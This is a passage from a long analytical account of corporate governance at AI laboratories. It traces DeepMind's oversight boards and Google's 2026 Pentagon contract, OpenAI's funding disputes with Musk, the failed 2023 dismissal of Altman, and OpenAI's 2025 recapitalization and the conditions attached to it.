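By then DeepMind had lost its health division, which it had started under Suleyman in February 2016. The division's app, Streams, was meant to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because the app used medical records, Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. He also promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services.

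In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news came that DeepMind's health division would become part of it. Partner hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind told Hodson that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and that the change did not let Google use patient data for other products. That narrow promise about data may have survived, but Google closed the panel of outsiders who were supposed to check on it, and the panel had no say in the decision.

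One member, Mike Bracken, had quit in December 2017. People familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken had asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors and that Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, defended it as more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak openly. Non-executive directors can vote on a board's decisions, though they usually can't speak openly about them.

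Google's external ethics council was even shorter-lived. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video with AI. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against Maven in 2018, and Google let the contract expire. It then published a set of AI principles, in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

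In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on applying its AI principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google cancelled the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. Staff could still force Google to back down in 2019, though in this case they used that power against a body meant to oversee the company.

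### Hassabis chooses trust

Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's goodwill. He concluded from the failed talks that building "real trust" would be more useful, and he wanted a position from which he could help decide safety questions as they came up. He also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis.

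The record of Google's boards and panels partly supports him. The safety board met once, the health panel closed and the external council never started. But Google could end or ignore all of them, so their failure is weak evidence about a board that Google could not dissolve. The nine-member board might have qualified, depending on its powers, but nobody tried it.

At first, Hassabis's approach seemed to bring him more influence. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put him in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep Google from falling behind in AI. Hassabis now ran the development of Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, and had more power over what Google released than any of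 the proposed boards would have given him.

In return, DeepMind had to supply Google's products. Its chief executive was now responsible for commercial deadlines, which gave him his own reason to dislike delays. The merger also affected the ban promised in 2014, which covered technology from DeepMind. That technology was easy to identify when DeepMind was a separate laboratory in London, but after the merger it was largely the same as Google's. The ban now either applied to Google's main AI models or no longer meant much.

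### The limits come out of the principles

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the weapons and surveillance limits from its AI principles. The post announcing the change, which Hassabis co-wrote, cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. Instead of listing forbidden applications, Google would ask whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweighed its foreseeable risks.

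In a later interview Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner argues that this contradicts what the post says, and he is right. Hassabis may have meant that the company's values were the same and only how it applied them had changed. Even so, people outside Google can check whether it has kept a promise not to build weapons, but not how it weighs risks and benefits in private.

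There is no public sign that Google overruled Hassabis when it removed the limits, and he may have changed his mind. In 2018 he had signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, as had Legg, the Google scientist Jeff Dean and DeepMind itself. If Hassabis came to think in 2025 that democracies needed military AI, then he had the influence he wanted inside Google and the limits were removed anyway, because trusting one person protects a commitment only while that person still wants to keep it.

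### The Pentagon agreement

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In April, Google agreed to the Pentagon's wording for classified work. It signed the deal on the 27th, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

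The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It says the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* describes this language as advisory and notes that nobody defined "appropriate". The government can ask Google to adjust the models' safety settings and content filters. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google has no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

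The classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google can't see what users ask the models or what they do with the answers. It therefore can't tell whether the Pentagon ignores the advice, and it would have no right to act even if it knew.

The protections against military use had become weaker with each new document.

| Document | What it ruled out | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
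| Sale agreement, 2014 | Military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology | The text is secret, so outsiders cannot check it or enforce it |
| Weapons pledge, 2018 | Supporting lethal autonomous weapons | Signers face no penalty for breaking it |
| Google's AI principles, 2018 | AI for weapons and for some surveillance | Google can rewrite them, and did in 2025 |
| Pentagon contract, 2026 | Nothing that is lawful; it advises against two uses | The government can ask for changes to the safety settings |

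Google defended the agreement. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company supports government work in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and the defence of critical infrastructure, and that offering access to commercial models on industry-standard terms was responsible. The spokesperson added that Google remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* reported that Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies".

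Google could also make the argument for elected control that applied to the atomic bomb, since a company that vetoes lawful military decisions takes a power that no voter gave it. Defence officials made this argument, while saying they did not want to carry out mass domestic surveillance or build fully autonomous weapons. But Google was free not to sell to the military, and DeepMind's founders had sold their company on the understanding that Google wouldn't.

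Google did turn down some military work that year. On 11 February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones, although it had been advancing. Its official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the decision came after an internal ethics review. So the review process could apparently still stop a project that was plainly a weapon. Refusing was cheap for a company of Google's size, as was giving up Maven, which was worth a few million dollars. The largest contract Google gave up after adopting its principles was a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2018. It cited the principles, but it also lacked some of the required security certifications.

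### The staff letter

On the day Google signed, Pichai received a letter from employees asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses could otherwise occur without employees knowing about them or being able to stop them. The Next Web reported more than 580 signatures and the Washington Examiner more than 600. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed, along with senior DeepMind researchers. About a third of the signers asked to stay anonymous because they feared retaliation.

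The organisers had already dismissed the safeguards under discussion as technically unenforceable. Space War reported that they cited a Pentagon policy that forbids outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. Their demand that Google reject all classified work would have excluded harmless uses too, but Google could have enforced this limit by itself, without seeing what happened on a military network.

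About 4,000 signatures had been enough to end Google's work on Maven. This time, current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that they had less leverage than before, and Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Government business had also become a much larger part of Google's plans. Since Maven, the company had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and supplied Gemini to the Pentagon's three million personnel for unclassified work.

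Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in Britain, said the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders. "But it's all left very broad," she said, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Hassabis could rely on years of dealing with Pichai in person, while his staff had to trust both men without seeing the discussions.

### Turner's counterproposal

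Alex Turner tried to give Google's leaders more precise terms to ask for. By his own account, he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and an oversight system, then sent it to Hassabis. The proposal would have ruled out uses such as choosing targets without human control, but allowed others such as missile defence.

Under the proposal, Google's chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise on military and surveillance contracts. Google Cloud, which sells the contracts, would get two of the body's seven seats. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but the company would have to disclose that in a yearly report to all its AI staff. Google could dissolve the body only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved violations. Turner had seen the 2018 principles disappear and wanted to make it harder for Google to remove a safeguard quietly.

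The review body's weak point was its dependence on the chief scientist. Turner had in mind Jeff Dean, who held the job and helped to lead Gemini. Dean had publicly opposed the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans and signed a legal brief in support of Anthropic. The New York Times reported in March that the brief had added to Pentagon officials' doubts about relying on Google. But Dean left Google in August, so the review body would have lost him within months.

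Turner is the only source for what happened to the proposal inside Google. He writes that Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, that more junior staff gave it a first review, and that the senior staff never got back to him. He also says that military and surveillance lawyers praised it, that Google never announced the deal internally, and that he learned of the deal through a group chat at 11:45 p.m. Walker's memo shows that Google did discuss the deal with its staff, but only after signing it.

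Because the final contract had no binding limits, Turner also guesses that Dean never threatened to resign. That inference is weak, since Dean may have made the threat and Pichai may have decided to risk losing him. Turner makes a stronger point when he asks what Hassabis achieved by taking part in Google's decisions. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but the contract's known terms contain no binding limit on weapons or surveillance. Nobody outside the company knows whether Hassabis asked for one.

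Turner left on 9 June 2026 without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, also resigned over the contract and said that management had lost its moral compass. Google kept the contract even though, as Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* noted, multiple employees had publicly given it as their reason for leaving.

### Hassabis gives up the chief executive's job

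On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai.

Pichai and Hassabis both presented the change as Hassabis's choice. In Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai wrote that the two had long been discussing a role in which Hassabis could give his full attention to shaping the future of AGI. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu promised that the mission to build AI responsibly would not change and that the unit would work with "absolute intention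 and velocity".

Others linked the change to Google's market position. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and several leading researchers had left for competitors. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, thought Google needed to catch up in coding, while Hassabis cared more about research that mattered less to its competitive position. This was one outsider's opinion, and Google did not attribute the change to delays. If Shipper was right, Google and Hassabis had come to want different things from the research.

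Much of the authority had moved earlier. In June 2025 Pichai had made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect and a senior vice president, reporting directly to him, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Kavukcuoglu still answered to Hassabis for his work at DeepMind, but Pichai no longer had to go through Hassabis to reach him. Kavukcuoglu also moved to California. Nolan (2026) described the August announcement as formalising Hassabis's shift away from daily management, and Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues had been responsible for Gemini "for a while".

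Pichai's memo put Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app under Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis would be "advising across models and research". He had wanted to help decide safety questions, but his new role was closer to Oppenheimer's on the General Advisory Committee. Pichai may well listen to him, and a chief scientist with a Nobel Prize can embarrass a company by objecting in public. But neither memo mentioned any right to delay a model or refuse a customer. Some DeepMind employees saw a further loss of influence for the unit because its head was now a senior vice president instead of a chief executive.

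Dean's departure after 27 years at Google became public on the same day. A spokesperson said the two moves were unconnected, and no public evidence links his decision to the Pentagon contract. He and three colleagues were starting Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that would use AI to speed up scientific research. Dean told the New York Times that the company might make decisions not purely in its financial interest. Google is a founding investor and will supply the company's cloud computing.

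## OpenAI from nonprofit to the failed dismissal of its chief executive, 2015–2023

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. He thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI. That December they launched OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory, which they co-chaired. Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher, directed the research, and Greg Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same role at OpenAI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, by then the chief executive, and took him back within five days.

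### What donors pledged and what they paid

Nobody owns a nonprofit, so formal authority over OpenAI lay with its board. In November 2015 Altman planned a board of himself, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders. He also planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and he meant to mention the bylaw in researchers' employment contracts. Musk replied that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*.

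When OpenAI (2015) announced the laboratory, it named Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and several others as donors who had together committed $1 billion. It encouraged researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise only $100 million. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) recounts that Musk thought this figure would sound hopeless and wrote that he would cover whatever the other donors did not provide.

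Donors paid about $133.2 million between 2016 and 2020, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), which is 13% of the pledge. TechStory reported from the tax filings that YC Research, one of the named donors, gave nothing. OpenAI says Musk contributed less than $45 million, at most about a third of the total, but in late 2017 Musk estimated that he had supplied 70% of the cash up to then. He received no shares for his gifts and had one vote on the board, but OpenAI depended on his next gift, which he was free to withhold.

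### The 2017 negotiations

In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed to increase its graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. That would cost up to $18 million over the next year. He believed less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough to build AGI. By November Brockman estimated that OpenAI could need up to $150 million for 2018, more than donors gave it in five years.

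Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that summer that OpenAI should have a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and to own between 50% and 60% of it. In mid-September he proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", he wrote, but he expected to lose it quickly as new investors and independent directors joined. His share of the votes would fall from

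4/7 = 57% to 4/12 = 33% and then 4/16 = 25%

This depended on Musk's cooperation. Under his terms, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of his four appointees could have stopped the board from growing, which would have preserved his majority.

Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They said the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and his conduct in the talks had convinced them that he cared a great deal about control, despite what he said. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to build AGI it would be "much more important than any individual". They admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had kept them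 from raising this earlier. They also wrote that they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgment and that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing.

Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. In October Musk asked, through his liaison Shivon Zilis, for two more board seats and a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time.

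Brockman considered this request in his private journal on 6 November and wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they set up a for-profit company three months later "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers later quoted the passage as evidence that the founders had deceived him. OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and argued that Brockman was explaining why they should turn down Musk's terms. The extracts support that reading of the sentence. But Brockman also wrote that Musk would be correct to say "we weren't honest with him in the end", because the others still hoped to set up a for-profit company without him, and this is harder for OpenAI to explain. Both sides chose what to quote with a trial in mind. A judge cited the journal when she sent the case to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance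 to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, DW reported.

Musk next proposed moving OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, where the team did not want to work. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and three weeks later he left the board. Musk was OpenAI's largest donor but had failed to get control of it, partly because Hoffman had stepped in when Musk stopped paying. The researchers' refusal mattered more at this stage because Musk could not easily have replaced them.

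### A promise to help a competitor

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also made an unusual commitment to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

Keeping this promise would require OpenAI to give up its main project when that project was probably most valuable. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, so whoever held the residual control rights would decide whether a competitor shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and had better than even odds of success.

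Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, made the Charter's promise to help such a competitor his top safety demand when OpenAI negotiated an investment from Microsoft in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that OpenAI had given Microsoft a veto over any merger with one, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. The Charter's wording did not change. The veto did not necessarily cancel the promise, since OpenAI might still have helped a competitor without merging with it, but it gave Microsoft, a funder with billions to lose, a say over the promise. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave out the promise (Euronews, 2026), though the Charter itself was still on its website that June.

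### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, which already employed about 100 people, most of OpenAI's staff. It was a limited partnership, in which one partner manages the business and the others supply money or work in return for a share of the profits. The nonprofit was the managing partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. According to *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019), they all signed agreements that the company's duty to the Charter came before their financial stakes.

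The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the company. Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time. Those who did could not vote on matters, such as payouts, where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI also capped what investors could earn, at 100 times their money for the first round. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Below the cap, an extra dollar of profit was worth as much to an investor as in any other company, so the cap gave investors hardly any reason to want less profit. It would have mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily rich. *Non-profit motives* describes a rule change that loosened the cap, which was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. It would have doubled in about four years if OpenAI had not recapitalized in 2025.

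Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and supplied computing power from its Azure cloud service. It invested another $10 billion in early 2023, after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had become hugely popular. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, notes that much of Microsoft's investment probably took the form of computing credit. Microsoft got no vote on the board, and its licence covered only technology short of AGI, with the board deciding when OpenAI had reached that point. But Altman once told an interviewer that Microsoft could effectively paralyse OpenAI's work by cutting off access to its servers.

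| Group | Formal power over the chief executive | What OpenAI would lose if it withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit directors | Could dismiss him by majority vote | Its governing body, which others could replace |
| Microsoft | None | Most of its computing power and future funding |
| Employees | None | The ability to build and run its models |
| Outside buyers of employees' shares | None | The staff's main chance to turn shares into cash |

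Studies of startups usually measure investors' control by counting their board seats. By that measure Microsoft had no control over OpenAI at all.

### Before the dismissal

In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (quoted in Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*). By that autumn the board had six members, and four votes were enough to dismiss the chief executive. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

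Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman to show the directors, RTÉ reported. In the autumn of 2023 he sent secret memos to the three outside directors, who had been discussing for weeks whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company, according to the New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026). Toner testified that the directors were concerned about "a pattern of behavior", with no single cause, Newsday reported. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the court that there had been misunderstandings and he had not been trying to deceive the board.

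### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the three outside directors and Sutskever dismissed Altman and removed him and Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They made Murati interim chief executive. They had given Microsoft and the other investors no real warning. Brockman resigned that evening.

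Over the weekend investors and senior managers pressed the directors to bring Altman back, and he returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that during his absence Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The directors refused to reinstate him, and on Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

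On Monday 20 November, employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. On the evening of 20 November, Confino (2023) described Microsoft as a backer that had invested billions but still could not tell OpenAI what to do.

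The employees also had money at stake. Outside investors had been preparing to buy shares from them, and during the crisis some of the buyers pulled back and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024, after Altman's return. The buyer, Thrive Capital, valued the company at $80 billion, compared with $29 billion the year before. Since

80 / 29 ≈ 2.76

shares worth $1 million at the earlier price would now fetch about $2.8 million, ignoring any dilution. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the rise as nearly 300%, but it was about 176%.

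On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers joined. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer later suggested to Altman in court that his conditions for returning had included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. In return, the old directors required Altman to stay off the new board at first and accept an independent review of the allegations against him, according to Lessin's *So Where's That New OpenAI Board?*

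### The review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and collected more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had described its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary was published.

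The summary deserves only moderate weight. The lawyers reported to directors who owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back, and the firm produced no written report that outsiders could check. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes a New Yorker passage in which a source calls this a lie. The findings in the old board's favour are more believable because they did not help the people who commissioned the review. Taylor told reporters that the old directors had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024).

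### Why the dismissal failed

WilmerHale's findings support the explanation that the dismissal failed because the directors handled it badly. They acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns, and did not expect to destabilise the company. They also gave the staff only one vague phrase, although Sutskever had been collecting examples for months. A fuller explanation might well have led some staff not to sign the letter. But directors who believed that Altman played people off against each other had reason to act in secret, for fear that he would use any warning to organise against them. Better preparation would not have given them control of Microsoft's computers or removed the staff's interest in the share sale.

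The loss of trust explains why the directors dismissed Altman better than it explains why the dismissal failed, since boards regularly replace chief executives they distrust. It was also more closely tied to safety than WilmerHale's summary suggests. Outside directors learn about a model's risks largely from the company's executives, so a board that cannot trust its chief executive cannot judge whether a release is safe. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, directors and executives testified about what they saw as Altman's resistance to the board's oversight. There is also some evidence of a deeper disagreement. Fortune (2025), drawing on excerpts from a book about OpenAI, reported that ChatGPT had set off a rush of funding that the safety-minded Sutskever could no longer control. But none of this testimony identifies a particular release that the board tried to stop by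 dismissing Altman.

The directors failed mainly because they had formal authority without real authority. Like the owner of Hart's mine with an indispensable manager, they controlled something that was worth little without the people who worked there. DeepMind's researchers would have had to start again if they had left Google, but OpenAI's staff could go to Microsoft, which had the computers, the money and a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, and could have put them back to work quickly.

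In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever doubted that their ability to leave would give them much influence once OpenAI was close to AGI. They were thinking of two founders leaving a company that could carry on without them. In 2023 more than 90% of employees threatened to leave together, and a funder was ready to hire them all.

The directors' only remaining option, and their strongest power, was to let OpenAI collapse. In their letter, employees complained that the board had told managers this "would be consistent with the mission". It could have been if closing OpenAI had stopped the research, but much of the work would probably have continued at Microsoft, an ordinary company with no nonprofit board above it, where the Charter would not have applied.

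Nobody knows how many employees would have moved to Microsoft. Signing the letter carried little risk, especially once almost every colleague had signed, and Microsoft would have had to replace the value of their shares. If the board had waited a few weeks, it might have kept more of them than it feared. But by Tuesday the directors had to weigh that chance against the probable loss of the company.

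### The "amoral drift" argument

Hart and another economist, Luigi Zingales, use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies tend to shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders $10 more per share because it plans to make the company dirtier, and a particular shareholder would give up $50 per share to prevent the damage. If that shareholder's decision settled the matter, they would refuse. If it had only a 1% chance of doing so, they would weigh

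0.01 × $50 = $0.50

against $10, and sell. Directors who see this coming may make the company dirtier themselves to keep bidders away. Many also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise the value of the shares.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts the argument to private AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from shareholders, but they paid employees and technology suppliers, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders", partly in claims on future profit. Superstakeholders want higher profits, as shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing, which an ordinary shareholder cannot. On this account, OpenAI's founders protected the board from the wrong group, and organising the company as a public benefit corporation would probably not have helped.

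The November crisis fits the argument's account of power very well. Two groups without a vote overturned the decision of a board that had no duty to shareholders. The argument about motive is weaker, as the chapter partly concedes by calling its reconstruction speculation. Employees had other reasons to sign, including loyalty to Altman, anger at an unexplained decision and fear for their jobs. Because nearly everyone signed, it is impossible to tell from the letter whether employees with more shares were keener to have him back.

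Sutskever's behaviour is hard to explain by money alone. At the trial he estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). It was presumably worth much less in 2023, but he still had more to lose than almost any other employee, and he voted to dismiss Altman anyway. He changed sides three days later, perhaps partly because of his stake.

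The board had not dismissed Altman to enforce a safety commitment, so his return was also not in itself the loss of one. Microsoft's reported veto over helping a competitor is better evidence of drift. OpenAI granted that veto to a company that was both its supplier and an investor, in an ordinary investment contract signed four years before any employee threatened to leave. The chapter is therefore too quick to call the threat from traditional shareholders "virtually nonexistent".

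The chapter suggests two remedies. One is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen, as judged by an outside party. But safety is hard to measure, and a researcher whose shares vest in three years has little reason to worry about a danger that may appear in twenty. The other is to borrow from lenders who care about the mission, so that the company can pay its staff in cash instead of shares. With one kind of bond, the company would owe nothing if it met its social goals. Another kind would convert into shares, diluting everyone else's, if the founders abandoned the mission. According to the chapter, private companies probably could not find enough people willing to lend on such terms. OpenAI had sought roughly that kind of money in 2015, and by 2020 it had received 13% of what donors pledged.

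## OpenAI's restructuring and the conditions attached to it, 2024–2026

In July 2023, four months before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over the next four years. Most safety commitments don't include a figure like this. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, another machine-learning researcher, and its aim was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

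Because the quantity was fixed, it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more machines. If the total had tripled each year, for example, the team's allotment would have fallen to

20% / 3 = 6.7% after one year and 20% / 9 = 2.2% after two

In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that the team had never come close to receiving the 20% of computing power it was promised and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for processors. Leike resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Sutskever also left. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept its promise because the company had never published how much computing power it had secured or how much the team used. The team could not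 enforce the promise either, because OpenAI's executives still decided who got computing power.

Superalignment was the first of four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in about two years, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a website by critics of the company's restructuring. The others were AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. But Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that other teams had taken over some of the work of Superalignment and AGI Readiness (Lopatto and Field, The Verge). About 200 people at OpenAI were working on safety by then.

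Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified at the same trial that OpenAI needed safety processes that "we know are being followed reliably", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

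In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business without the nonprofit's supervision. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake and fund causes such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had expected, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a funding round of up to $40 billion, but the total could be halved if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

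A campaign called Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Oliver Hart and former OpenAI employees signed its letter. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of charities, unions and philanthropic groups, also objected, as did Meta, a competitor. Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, led a $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. The board rejected the offer. Press reports at the time estimated that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth about $30 billion under the plan.

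The two attorneys general had more power than these critics because they supervise charities and could have sued to block the deal. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025), Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

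Investors still got much of what they wanted when OpenAI recapitalized on 28 October 2025. They received ordinary shares, with no cap on their profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received about 27%. The Foundation will get additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Its stake implied a value for the whole company of

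$130 billion / 0.26 = $500 billion

so a tenfold rise would take the company to about $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that this reward could lead the Foundation to favour speed when the public would benefit from caution.

The Foundation also gave up its right to all profits above the old caps. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of those caps, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Foundation got a fair price, though Jennings hired an independent financial adviser to examine the deal. By the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Like other charitable owners, it therefore has a conflict of interest between imposing safety limits and earning money for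 grants.

### What the two states required

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions. The most detailed list of them is in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The table gives the main conditions.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, through special "Class N" shares, and can remove them | Other shareholders can also remove some directors |
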